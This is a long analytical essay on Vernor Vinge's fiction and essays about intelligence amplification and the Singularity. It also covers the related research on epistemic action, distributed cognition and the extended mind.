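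Dunbar explains that with practice, the unconscious part of Norman's mind gets better at searching and passes on only what bears on the problem. If Norman sees a car and wonders what make it is, the search takes about a tenth of a second and feels to him like remembering. He had the whole store once he had copied it, but it became useful as memory only when his unconscious mind could select what to recall. Bush wanted people to do the selecting by building trails, and Ashby wanted a machine to do it. Norman does it without noticing, so it is fast, but he can't always control it. The store contains fiction as well as fact, and when he is about to wade across a pond, he suddenly remembers an adventure story in which a tentacle drags a villain under the water.

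Better retrieval doesn't help Norman much with facts he lacks the background to understand. Dunbar's example is differential equations. Norman could call up a definition at once but wouldn't understand it, because he has only reached algebra. He would have to study the same preliminary material as any schoolchild, though he could do it much faster by picking the best explanations from many textbooks. Dunbar guesses that Norman could get well into calculus in a couple of hours. Norman finds nearly all the government's top secrets unintelligible and most of the rest boring.

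The store also doesn't give the chimpanzee skill or judgement. When he steals a light aircraft, he remembers the manual's warning against climbing steeply at low speed, but he sees a fence ahead, pulls back hard on the stick, and stalls into the pond. He tries to hitch a lift without realising that a talking chimpanzee will attract attention. Later he offers his services to two Soviet spies, a trick he learned from novels about double agents, and realises too late that they will either get the secrets out of him or kill him.

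Norman does work out one thing that American intelligence has missed completely. He knows from Files that the only known Soviet agent in the area is useless and that the new Soviet leaders are clever. From these and many smaller details, he correctly concludes that the Soviets are stronger than they look and that something is wrong with the official picture of their spying, though he can't give a specific reason. The facts were already in Files, but no one person had ever known them all.

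The people chasing Norman rely too much on machines to remember things for them. The only plans of the Labyrinth are in Files, and Norman has erased the location of his computer from them. General Alvin Pederson, who commands the Labyrinth, travels through it in cars that follow taped instructions and doesn't know where his own office is. He estimates a search of the tunnels would take years. Pederson cuts the cable between Files and Norman's computer, but by then Norman has his own copy.

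Splitting a mind between two places also has physical effects. Soldiers fire a nerve gas that makes people obey whoever speaks to them. It works fully on the spies but only partly on Norman, because part of his mind is miles away underground. He orders the spies to lift him through a trapdoor, then runs. When he gets too far from the computer, his thoughts break up into missile positions, scraps of novels and finally strings of digits. The soldiers find him frozen in front of a window.

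### The story's numbers

Vinge says he had no technical knowledge of computers at the time, but most of his figures fit together. Files normally supplied about 10¹⁰ bits a day to all its users. After Norman found the connection, the daily figure climbed to more than 10¹² and then to 10¹⁴, which is

$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{bits}}{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}$$

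These bits went by cable to Norman's computer. The wireless link from there to his brain could also have carried them, since Dunbar puts its capacity at several billion bits a second. Ten days at the top rate would transfer 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes in modern units. That is the entire contents of Files and almost exactly the amount Norman took over six weeks. The Library of Congress fills barely a tenth of Files, or about 12.5 terabytes, somewhat less than Vinge guessed in 2011.

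The distance limit makes much less sense. Dunbar says that Norman can't go much further than 15 miles and stay sane, because the signals would take too long to arrive. He compares it to holding a conversation with a distant spacecraft. But 15 miles is about 24 kilometres, and at the speed of light the delay is

$$\frac{24\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km per second}} = 0.00008\ \text{seconds} = 0.08\ \text{milliseconds}$$

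A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, more than ten times the longest delay Norman can tolerate in the story, and signals between distant parts of the brain commonly take several milliseconds. If he could tolerate a delay of 10 milliseconds, he could go 3,000 kilometres, far beyond the Canadian border he was trying to reach. Dunbar's team had also programmed corrections for the delay. The limit is an important plot device because it helps ordinary people catch someone who keeps outwitting them. Pederson admits that they caught Norman more or less by accident. He thinks Norman would have worked out the limit and found a way round it if he had had more time.

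### Who goes first

With Norman drugged in a hospital bed, Dunbar and Pederson argue about whether to try the technique on a human. Dunbar raises the problem that had worried Bush. He says there is now so much knowledge that nobody can become skilled in more than two or three fields, and the rest will sit in "electronic warehouses" without anyone connecting it. He argues that a person joined to a computer could make those connections. Dunbar had argued earlier that Norman was as loyal as a human child, and that Norman had only done ahead of time what the project intended him to do.

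Pederson replies that in less than six hours Norman, a laboratory animal, has escaped from the most secure post in America, evaded a large armed force and detected an unknown spy network. Norman did this with a child's judgement, and an adult human would presumably make fewer mistakes. Pederson asks whom Dunbar would choose to receive "godhood" first. If that person turned out to be even slightly unstable, no one could stop them, because no one could outthink them. Pederson calls the technique the only advance in weaponry in a hundred thousand years, and he intends to have it banned.

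Engelbart's reason for starting with programmers was speed, while Pederson worries about character and power, which matter more as the gains get larger. Someone who can defeat an army by thinking is a threat even if their first project is worthy, whereas a programmer who merely works twice as fast is not.

Then Pederson's aide calls to say that one of the captured spies knows of a Soviet project that has wired a dog to a computer. A Soviet leader means to use the technique on himself once it works. Pederson drops his opposition, because he now thinks disaster is certain if a dictator becomes superhuman, but only probable if the Americans create a superhuman first.

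The news gives the Americans a reason to hurry, but it doesn't help Pederson decide whom to choose. He also assumes that whoever goes first will stay ahead and that the two sides have no way to agree to stop, though neither has tried. Both projects are secret, and one of the spy's main duties was to obstruct any American equivalent. Pederson is fatalistic partly because four years earlier he saw the arrival of the fusion pack, a cheap source of almost unlimited power that caused a worldwide depression. He has concluded that no invention can really be suppressed. He thinks Dunbar's invention is worse because it would increase people's ability to invent. That idea is close to Good's intelligence explosion, with amplified people in place of the machines.

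### Campbell's letter

Vinge never wrote the important story about the human hero. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He later added a comic fourth option, making them senile.

Vinge could write Norman, the hero of "Bookworm, Run!", because Norman is in effect a child with an enormous library. Readers can see his mistakes, and they can follow his successes because he draws on facts that Vinge was able to make up. A writer can also spend a month on an idea that the character has in a second, or settle the solution first and plant the clues afterwards. These methods can make a character seem very fast or very well informed, but they can't supply an insight that no human has had. Vinge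 gave Marshall an example of such an insight, though for a different purpose. He said that if the Singularity came through IA, someone might wake up one morning and find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved, as obvious as balancing a chequebook had been a few weeks before. An author could describe that morning without having the proof, but would need it to write out the character's thoughts.

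While writing fiction, Vinge had extrapolated from known technology, one reasonable step at a time, and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He came to think that forecasters would hit the same problem as novelists once people created intelligences greater than their own. In his analogy, a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. This is the idea behind his Singularity, which he developed at length in a 1993 essay.

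The argument from novels to forecasts is weaker than it looks. A poor chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, Pederson has no idea what an amplified dictator would do on any particular day, but he has good reason to expect the dictator to get his way. Campbell's objection applies to predicting particular actions. Forecasts of the outcome would fail too only if it were also hard to know what the greater minds would want. That is plausible for a mind quite unlike a human one, but less so for a known person with known ambitions who has just become much cleverer. Physical limits such as the speed of light would presumably hold in either case.

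Vinge wrote in 2001 that he had come to see even more clearly how much his outlook in the 1960s owed to ideas that Licklider, Ashby and Good, among others, had "put into the air". He doesn't say that he had read any of them at school. Dunbar does speak of "human-computer symbiosis", almost the title of Licklider's paper, but Licklider had in mind a person sitting at a screen, who could walk away from the computer.

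### From one person to everyone

Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981) takes place partly inside a computer network that people experience as a world. The characters enter it through brain-computer links. Vinge called it "the Other Plane", and told Marshall he regretted not thinking of the word "cyberspace". Two of the story's minds end up on the network by opposite routes.

One character begins as a program and grows into a mind without anyone intending it. It runs too slowly to pass for a person in live conversation, so it communicates with long delays. I. J. Good had defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, and said much less about how long it might take. A mind that needs an hour to compose a reply might still plan very well. Faster hardware would remove its one obvious handicap, but until then people who judged it by its conversation would underestimate it.

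The other begins as an old woman who is moving herself into the network piece by piece, so that something of her will continue after her body dies. Norman could not function without both his brain and his computer, but she is trying to make the part of her in the network able to manage alone. If she succeeds, a process that began as IA will end with a mind running entirely on machines, with no clear point at which amplifying a person became building an AI.

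Moving gradually makes it easier to believe that she survives, because there is no single moment at which a copy replaces her, but it doesn't prove that she does. A program that took over her habits and memories one at a time could also end up as a very good imitation. Her friends on the network know her only through what she does there, so they would have no obvious way to tell the difference.

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge extended the change to almost the whole human race and kept it offstage, as Campbell's letter had taught him to do. The programmer Hal Finney summarised the novel in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) answered in *Re: Singularity*. The novel's characters spend the Singularity in stasis, where no time passes for them, and emerge to find the Earth mysteriously empty of people. The one who had lived closest to the event remembers technology that gave people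 something like telepathy. Humanity seems to have been joining into a group mind far more powerful than its members. Finney noted that advanced AI does not appear to have been the cause.

A group mind would change Pederson's problem, because if everyone joined at once, no single person would get godhood first. But people would join at different times, and those who joined early could shape the mind that others joined later. Anyone who preferred to stay out might have no society left to live in, which is roughly the situation of the novel's survivors.

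Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and expected the real Singularity to come from it, agreed that Vinge's early stories were about enhancing human intelligence. He thought this made them easier to write, because enhancement is a two-stage cycle in which people improve the technology and the technology then improves the people. A self-improving AI needs only one stage, so it would move too fast for human characters to keep up. If he was right, the prominence of amplified humans in Vinge's fiction is poor evidence that they are the most likely route to the Singularity, because a writer who wants human characters has a reason to write about them anyway.

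The speed of the two-stage cycle depends on the method. Yudkowsky was thinking of brain surgery that would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective. If each generation of enhanced people needed 20 years to grow up before it could improve the method for the next, there would be only five rounds in a century, however clever they became. Norman took six weeks to go from getting poor marks to knowing the contents of every government file, because he copied knowledge that other people had already written down. Vinge cited Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983) as an example of an even faster transition, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning.

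## Vinge's case for amplified humans as the first superhuman minds, 1993–2012

By the early 1980s Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, was also making his case outside fiction. In 1982, on a panel at an AI conference, he used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his first attempt at the subject in print. He gave the full argument ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

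In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the person could reasonably count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the previous thirty, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

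He based these dates mainly on the steady improvement in computer hardware, and they depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the factor might be ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, they close a thousandfold gap in about 20 years, by 2012, and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, by 2058. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, which fits Vinge's range.

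Vinge also thought that having several routes made the event more likely. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of succeeding by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

But Vinge wrote that the first three all needed better hardware, and in notes he added in 2003, Vinge said that the biological route did too, indirectly. So suppose hardware has a 60% chance of continuing to improve, and each route has a 50% chance if it does and none if it doesn't. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to

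$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^4) \approx 56\%$$

These percentages are made up. They show only that four routes with a common weak point give less reassurance than four separate ones.

### The argument for amplification

People who talked about creating superhuman minds usually had an AI project in mind. In 1993 Vinge grouped computer networks and human–computer interfaces together as the alternative, under the name intelligence amplification. His argument that it would be easier has four steps:

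1. Whenever people get better at finding information and passing it on, they gain something over their natural intelligence.
2. Someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on probably any written intelligence test.
3. Humans already contain solutions to the hardest problems in developing a mind.
4. So building outwards from people should be easier than working out what people really are and then building a machine that is all of that.

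He concluded that IA was "very likely" a much easier road than AI alone, though he didn't want AI research to get less money.

The claim about information is true of almost any useful tool, so it proves less than it seems to. Readers and writers have had this kind of gain for about five thousand years without becoming superhuman. Access to a store of knowledge helps most when someone has already found the answer and the person asking can understand it, which is why Norman, Vinge's chimpanzee, gained nothing from looking up differential equations. Vinge had a better example in Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if the people running them hadn't been able to ask one another for help there. But the gain was to the whole group, and it came from other people's thinking as much as from any machine.

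Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge gave a stronger reason to expect the gains to continue. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers can run such trials faster still. An engineer who tests a thousand bridge designs in a simulation learns things that no library contains. The engineer still has to think of designs worth testing, or leave that to the machine too, as Ashby proposed.

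Vinge's claim about intelligence tests was a plausible guess. A workstation could look up words and do the arithmetic, and the PhD holder could handle analogies and patterns. But a test score indicates a person's other abilities only because people take the test without help. Some tests ask people to repeat a string of digits from memory. Anyone with a pencil can do that perfectly, but their score then doesn't measure their memory. Full marks also can't show that someone exceeds the best humans if the best humans get full marks too. The people who wrote the test already knew the answer to every question, whereas a superhuman mind would have to do better on problems that nobody has solved.

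The claim that humans have a head start is the strongest part of the argument. In *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four things a machine with general intelligence would need. It would have to recognise objects like a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. Nearly every adult can already do all four, but Brooks thought that building a machine that could do them might take ten years or a hundred.

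Adults don't know how they do them, however. That hardly matters to someone who uses an external tool through the eyes and hands, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to connect a computer directly to the brain or improve the brain itself. Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to control robotic arms through brain implants, said in the same issue that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories.

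Vinge's conclusion also depends on the assumption that people would have to understand themselves before they could build a machine mind. Engineers might instead train a very capable machine without understanding it. Vinge acknowledged this possibility in his 2003 notes, where he wrote that biological methods might make possible the "teaching" or "embryonic development" of machines, though he wasn't sure engineers would ever master them. Engineers later built large language models by training them on text, without first working out how people use language. That removes much of the difficulty Vinge saw in building AI.

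Another argument, which Vinge did not make, supports the narrower claim that amplified people would come first. A person working with a machine can always submit the machine's answer unchanged, so the pair should do at least as well as the machine alone and reach any standard no later. This holds only if the person knows when to defer and doesn't slow the machine down. Tests of human–computer teams can show whether people do both. Even if they do, their lead might last only a few months, when the machine is about to overtake everyone but a person can still improve its work.

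Vinge called his historical support conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an addition to a simpler kind of life made of growing crystals. If so, the addition took over completely, because nothing alive today needs the crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that partnership between organisms drives much of evolution. Her best-known example is more encouraging because both partners survive. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from bacteria that moved into other cells. We can't tell from these cases which one a partnership between people and computers would resemble.

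### How much the human part holds back the whole

The limit on how much a computer could have sped up Licklider's work applies to any job that a person shares with a machine. Call the share of the original working time that only the person can do *h*, and suppose the machine does everything else *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some parts can run faster. The overall speedup never exceeds 1/*h*, however fast the machine gets.

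| Share only the person can do | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 15% (Licklider's estimate for himself) | 4.3 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

To work a hundred times faster, a person must hand over at least 99% of the job. This is a problem for Vinge's argument. Amplification is easier than AI because the human supplies so many abilities that nobody has to build, but large gains require the machine to do nearly everything, including many things the human used to do. The further amplification goes, the more building the tool resembles building an AI.

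The formula measures only speed. If the remaining 1% consists of deciding what is worth doing, it could matter more than the other 99%. Someone might also use better tools to attempt a problem they could never have solved unaided, so there would be no original working time to compare against.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, living through a year every 32 seconds, and expected the prisoner to find a way out. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think.

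Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, but Vinge found it hard to say what else. He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of a dog's life would take less than nine hours. He doubted that those years would produce any human insight. In the original essay he added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" before being sped up might be different. The slightly different version he published in the Whole Earth Review that winter omits this qualification, which is important because it suggests that how a mind is organised limits what it can do with extra time.

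A computer speeds up only the work given to it, while its user's brain continues at its usual pace, so a person using one is not even weakly superhuman in the full sense. The results can still look like those of a faster mind, as when a mathematician finishes in an afternoon a calculation that would once have taken a lifetime. On tasks like that, amplification had reached something like weak superhumanity well before 1993.

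Whether an amplified person could reach strong superhumanity depends partly on whether people are to some greater mind as dogs are to people. A dog would gain nothing from a library, but people can use language and paper to follow a very long argument one step at a time. If every idea breaks down into steps that a person can follow, then enough time, storage and patience would let an amplified person understand anything a greater mind could. But some ideas may require a mind to grasp many things at once, just as multiplying large numbers without paper requires holding too many digits in memory. If those ideas can't be written down in pieces that make sense separately, tools that store and calculate won't be enough.

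Vinge thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at many different rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem they were working on. In a 1996 essay that he reprinted with a later set of replies, Vinge compared such minds to bacteria, which swap genes across what would be species boundaries in other organisms, and to companies, which merge and split while much of the losing companies' knowledge survives.

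Amplification might produce minds like these if it connected people closely enough to one another and to machines, though a faster calculator or search engine would not. People like the idea of IA because they expect to take part in what comes next, but someone who had merged with others might no longer exist as a separate person. Even a mind that grew without merging would face this problem. Vinge wrote that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more, and he asked what fellow feeling it could have for its earlier self.

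### Projects for researchers

The projects Vinge proposed in 1993 were much more modest. He wanted displays and controls that would let people apply their intuition to problems that programmers normally left entirely to machines. His example was hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making small improvements. He wanted artists and computers to combine their abilities more fully, and chess tournaments to admit teams of people and programs. He thought existing programs for advising decision-makers behaved too much like oracles, and wanted them to take guidance as well as give answers. He also wanted people to be able to use networks away from their desks, which companies were already working on.

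Two other projects involved groups. The first was to use local networks, which could help a team do better than its members could alone by sharing data, keeping meetings on the subject and separating people's expertise from their egos. Vinge suggested treating the team as a "combination organism" and inventing rules of order for it. The second was to use the worldwide internet, which could do something similar on a much larger scale. He thought this project was progressing fastest and might lead to the Singularity before anything else did.

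He also listed work on artificial limbs, direct links to the brain, and experiments that would give developing animal embryos access to simulated nerve structures. Most of the rest of the list needed no new science, and ordinary computer science departments could have started on it at once. That supports his view that IA was easier to begin, but it is little evidence that such projects would lead to a superhuman mind, since a project could greatly improve meetings without making the group superhuman.

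### The replies that Hanson collected

In 1998 Robin Hanson gathered comments on the Singularity from thirteen people, including himself, and Vinge replied to each of them. Much of the discussion concerned superhuman minds in general, but several objections apply directly to human amplification.

Hanson pointed out that for decades, computers and better communications had in effect made engineers much smarter, yet computer chips had kept improving at about the same rate because designing them had also become harder. This is evidence about people using tools to build better tools, and it shows steady progress, whereas progress would have accelerated in an intelligence explosion. The tools may still have been essential to that progress. Vinge had written in 1993 that hardware would stop improving if people couldn't automate enough of the design work, and he would presumably have taken Hanson's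 example as a sign that they were automating enough of it.

The philosopher Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines. He expected a "surge", in which superintelligence would spread quickly but change the world less abruptly than Vinge predicted. Someone who thinks very fast still has to wait for experiments, raise money and get other people to cooperate. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law, with the rest of society as the slow part. Vinge answered that he hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer, but still expected a very fast one.

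In his reply to More, Vinge also described how progress might fail. He proposed a half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best possible effectiveness of software, *E*, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, *H*:

$$E = k \log_2 H$$

Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same fixed amount, *k*. If effectiveness starts at zero, hardware a thousand times more powerful would bring it to about 10*k*, and hardware a million times more powerful only to about 20*k*. Vinge said he wasn't claiming this as a true principle, but by 2003 he considered the difficulty of organising complex software the strongest argument against the Singularity. That difficulty would probably hinder AI more than IA because a human mind is already organised, although an amplified person would also depend on a lot of software.

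Hanson also objected to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding. Goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, but Hanson expected people, who can, to grasp at least the general nature of a greater mind. Damien Sullivan went further and argued that a broad-minded person with enough time and information could understand anything such a mind did. If they are right, the dog analogy fails and strong superhumanity would be much less strange than Vinge supposed.

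Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human. It would base its decisions on what came up from a huge organisation working beneath its awareness, much as people already rely on mental processes they don't notice. Such a creature would seem to itself to have extraordinarily good intuition.

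This is the most promising picture of how an amplified human could be superhuman and still recognisably the same person. It also partly avoids the limit on speed, since the conscious part would not have to examine everything. But the person could no longer check most of the work. Whatever chose which conclusions reached the conscious part would strongly influence the decisions, even if the person always had the final say.

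Anders Sandberg considered how quickly such advantages might spread. In the 1980s Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone but the rich had one, but by 1998 it was ordinary. If amplifiers spread like that, the first users would have little time to pull ahead. Vinge thought differences between countries would matter less, but that something like a third world might appear all over the globe, "even city block by city block".

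### What Vinge changed

Vinge kept listing routes to the Singularity in later essays and talks, but divided them differently. The table gives each route's place in five of his lists.

| Route | 1993 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
| People plus computer networks | 2nd | 2nd | 4th | 3rd | 1st |
| IA through human–computer interfaces | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
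| Biological improvement of the brain | 4th | part of IA | 3rd | not listed | not listed |
| Digital Gaia, a world of small networked processors | not listed | 3rd | 5th | 4th | 4th |

The order is weak evidence of what he thought most likely. He gave the 2010 talk to AI researchers and the 2011 talk to librarians, and may have started with what would interest each audience.

Between 2003 and 2005, Vinge's case for IA came to rely less on the claim that IA was easy. He had begun to distinguish a hard takeoff, in which the change takes hours or days, from a soft one, which takes years or decades. Vinge (2005) presented IA as a way to try for a soft takeoff. It could help researchers keep up with events as they accelerated, and together with the internet it could bring in very large numbers of thoughtful people. He acknowledged that this might not slow the transition at all, but thought it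 might give people some control. IA could serve this purpose even if it arrived after AI, provided it was good enough, soon enough, for people to follow what was happening.

Vinge did not always expect a soft takeoff, or one led by people. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a 2007 talk in which Vinge said that AIs would drive the change and suddenly go far beyond human ability. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his 2008 essay, where he imagined a research group that tries variations on a theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. Amplified humans would have almost no part in such a transition, except perhaps as members of the research group.

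In his 2008 essay, published in the same issue as Zorpette's and Horgan's articles, Vinge set out five scenarios and predicted that the Singularity would come from some combination of them. He thought the goal of IA was near. He imagined a display in front of the user's eyes that combined internet search with mathematics and modelling, giving the user a kind of artificial intuition about their surroundings. He thought the biological scenario had much in common with this, and expected drugs for the intellect to become a bigger issue than drugs in sport. If humanity and its networks together became superhuman, people might still be able to argue about whether anything had happened. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because everyday objects would behave so strangely, and its intelligence would be nothing like a human's.

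Brooks, writing in that issue, expected people to stay ahead of their machines by putting the same technology into their own heads and bodies. Vinge (2010) was more doubtful. He told the AI researchers that IA could proceed gradually, but that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs", by which he seems to have meant that people could not keep up indefinitely. He said that the human side of a network could never have more than a few billion people, while the machine side had "a lot more headroom". If machines did a thousandth as much useful thinking as all of humanity, and their total doubled every two years, they would match humanity in 20 years and do a thousand times as much in 40. Brooks's plan would work only if the machinery inside people improved as fast as the machinery outside them, and by then the biological part would contribute very little.

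Vinge still gave amplified humans an early role. He called people and their near-term enhancements "a form of first-mover", able to keep up with the first events and perhaps influence them. By this time he was comparing the Singularity to the Cambrian explosion, when many complex animals appeared relatively suddenly about half a billion years ago, and he expected a similar variety of minds. He also hoped that later minds would want ordinary humans around as a backup, since disasters can happen to anyone.

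In 2011 Vinge told the librarians that IA might eventually produce solutions as fast as people could imagine problems. A person with such a tool would be extremely effective, but would mainly choose the problems. In a 2012 talk on group minds at Singularity University in California, he described networks of people as the route that was most obviously succeeding.

Vinge told Marshall, in an interview from about this time, that all the routes would mix together. He considered the internet route a plausible soft takeoff and thought the others could be hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether they were part of an arms race. He said non-biological minds could probably be much faster and larger, so the great virtue of the human routes was that they gave people a way to guide the transition. He had already written in 1993 that advances in AI would often be useful in intelligence amplification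 (IA), and vice versa. If the best tool for amplifying a person is itself an AI, it may be very hard to tell whether the person or the AI became superhuman first.

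## Whether a tool can be part of a mind, 1994–2026

Vinge thought that a close enough connection to a computer could make a person superhuman. Whether such a person would count as superhuman depends on where a mind ends. A person with a network may be one mind greater than any before it if a tool can be part of a mind, but is otherwise an ordinary mind with very good equipment, much as owning a car doesn't make anyone a faster runner. The person would solve the same problems either way, so a test of performance can't settle which description is right. Psychologists and philosophers have instead studied how people use tools and argued about what makes something part of a mind.

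### Turning the pieces in Tetris

In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall down the screen, and the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes and found that they turned the shapes more than they needed to. A shape with four orientations arrives in any of them and may have to land in any of them, so a player who decided where it should go before touching it would press the rotate key 0, 1, 2 or 3 times with equal probability, or 1.5 times on average. Real players pressed it more often, and they occasionally began within a tenth of a second of a shape appearing, before all of it was on the screen.

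Kirsh and Maglio concluded that people were turning the shapes in order to think about them. They called this an epistemic action, a physical action that makes a mental task quicker, easier or more reliable. A pragmatic action, by contrast, brings the goal closer. Their best evidence came from shapes that were still emerging. Turning one can reveal its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Players did this more often when the visible part could belong to two different shapes in the same column, which is when a turn gives new information. They turned a shape no more than usual when its column was enough to identify it, although no player reported noticing that different shapes started in different columns.

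Turning a shape on the screen is also much faster than imagining the turn. Kirsh and Maglio report that a physical quarter-turn takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while a mental one takes 800 to 1,200. The mental figure comes from a pilot test of three players, but the gap is large. At the game's top speed, a shape falls the full height of the screen in three seconds. A player would need all of that time to imagine the shape's three other orientations at a second each, but less than one second to turn it three times.

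Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that people undid a larger share of their moves as they got better at the game. Later researchers who sampled a wider range of skill found the opposite trend, so experts may not rely on undoing moves more than beginners do. The original finding shows that people use the screen to do some of their thinking, but a critic can accept that and still say the thinking itself happens in the head.

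### A ship's crew

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on US Navy ships, where several people share the work, and described it in his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, crew members on each side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and report the bearings by telephone. Another crew member writes the bearings in a log, and another draws each one as a line on the chart; the lines cross at the ship's position. The person drawing the lines can find this position without seeing the landmarks, using bearings from people who don't need to know where the ship is.

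Some of the work had been done for the crew long before they came aboard. To find the ship's speed in knots, navigators can take the distance it covered in three minutes, in yards, and drop the last two digits. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship that covers 1,500 yards is travelling at

$$\frac{1{,}500}{2{,}000} \times 20 = 15\ \text{knots}$$

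A navigator who knows the rule does no multiplication or division. Hutchins also watched a crew whose main compass failed on the way into harbour. They had to correct every bearing by adding several numbers under pressure. After many attempts, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic, though nobody had designed it.

Hutchins treated the crew and its instruments as a single computing system, an approach researchers call distributed cognition. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts it with the extended mind, which is about when a resource belongs to one person's mind. Distributed cognition is about how people, tools and established practices coordinate their work, so it is closer to Vinge's idea of networks and their users waking up together. But a group can compute something without being a mind or being superhuman. Given enough time, one trained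 navigator could take and plot all the bearings, so the larger crew mainly adds speed.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the stronger claim that tools can literally be parts of one person's mind. They began with three people judging whether a shape fits a socket. The first imagines turning the shape. The second can press a button that turns it on a screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the third person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers pointed out that the button does the same work, and that the only obvious difference is that the button is outside the skull.

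Clark and Chalmers drew a general principle from this, which philosophers call the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that everyone would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. They also applied the principle to pen-and-paper multiplication and to Scrabble players who shuffle their tiles to look for words.

The philosopher Brie Gertler divides Clark and Chalmers's argument into a part about processing, which includes the Tetris cases, and a more contentious part about beliefs. For the part about beliefs, Clark and Chalmers imagined Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and goes there too. Everyone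 agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

One could say instead that Otto only believes that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers thought this was needlessly complicated, because the notebook would then be part of the explanation of nearly everything he does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagined a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto goes there, so he and Otto seem to have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

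Clark and Chalmers answered several objections by pointing to similar weaknesses in ordinary memory. Otto can lose his notebook, but Inga can also lose access to her memories when she gets drunk. He doesn't take the notebook into the shower, but she can't recall much while asleep either. Another objection was that Otto has to read the address, while Inga simply remembers it. They replied that the cyborg in *The Terminator* sees his memories displayed in front of his eyes, and these are still memories.

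Clark and Chalmers did not think that everything a person might look up is already in their mind. They listed features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

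They were unsure about the fourth condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them. Under these conditions, a guidebook that someone opens once doesn't count as part of that person's mind. A spouse might, if the couple depend on each other enough, and so might a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

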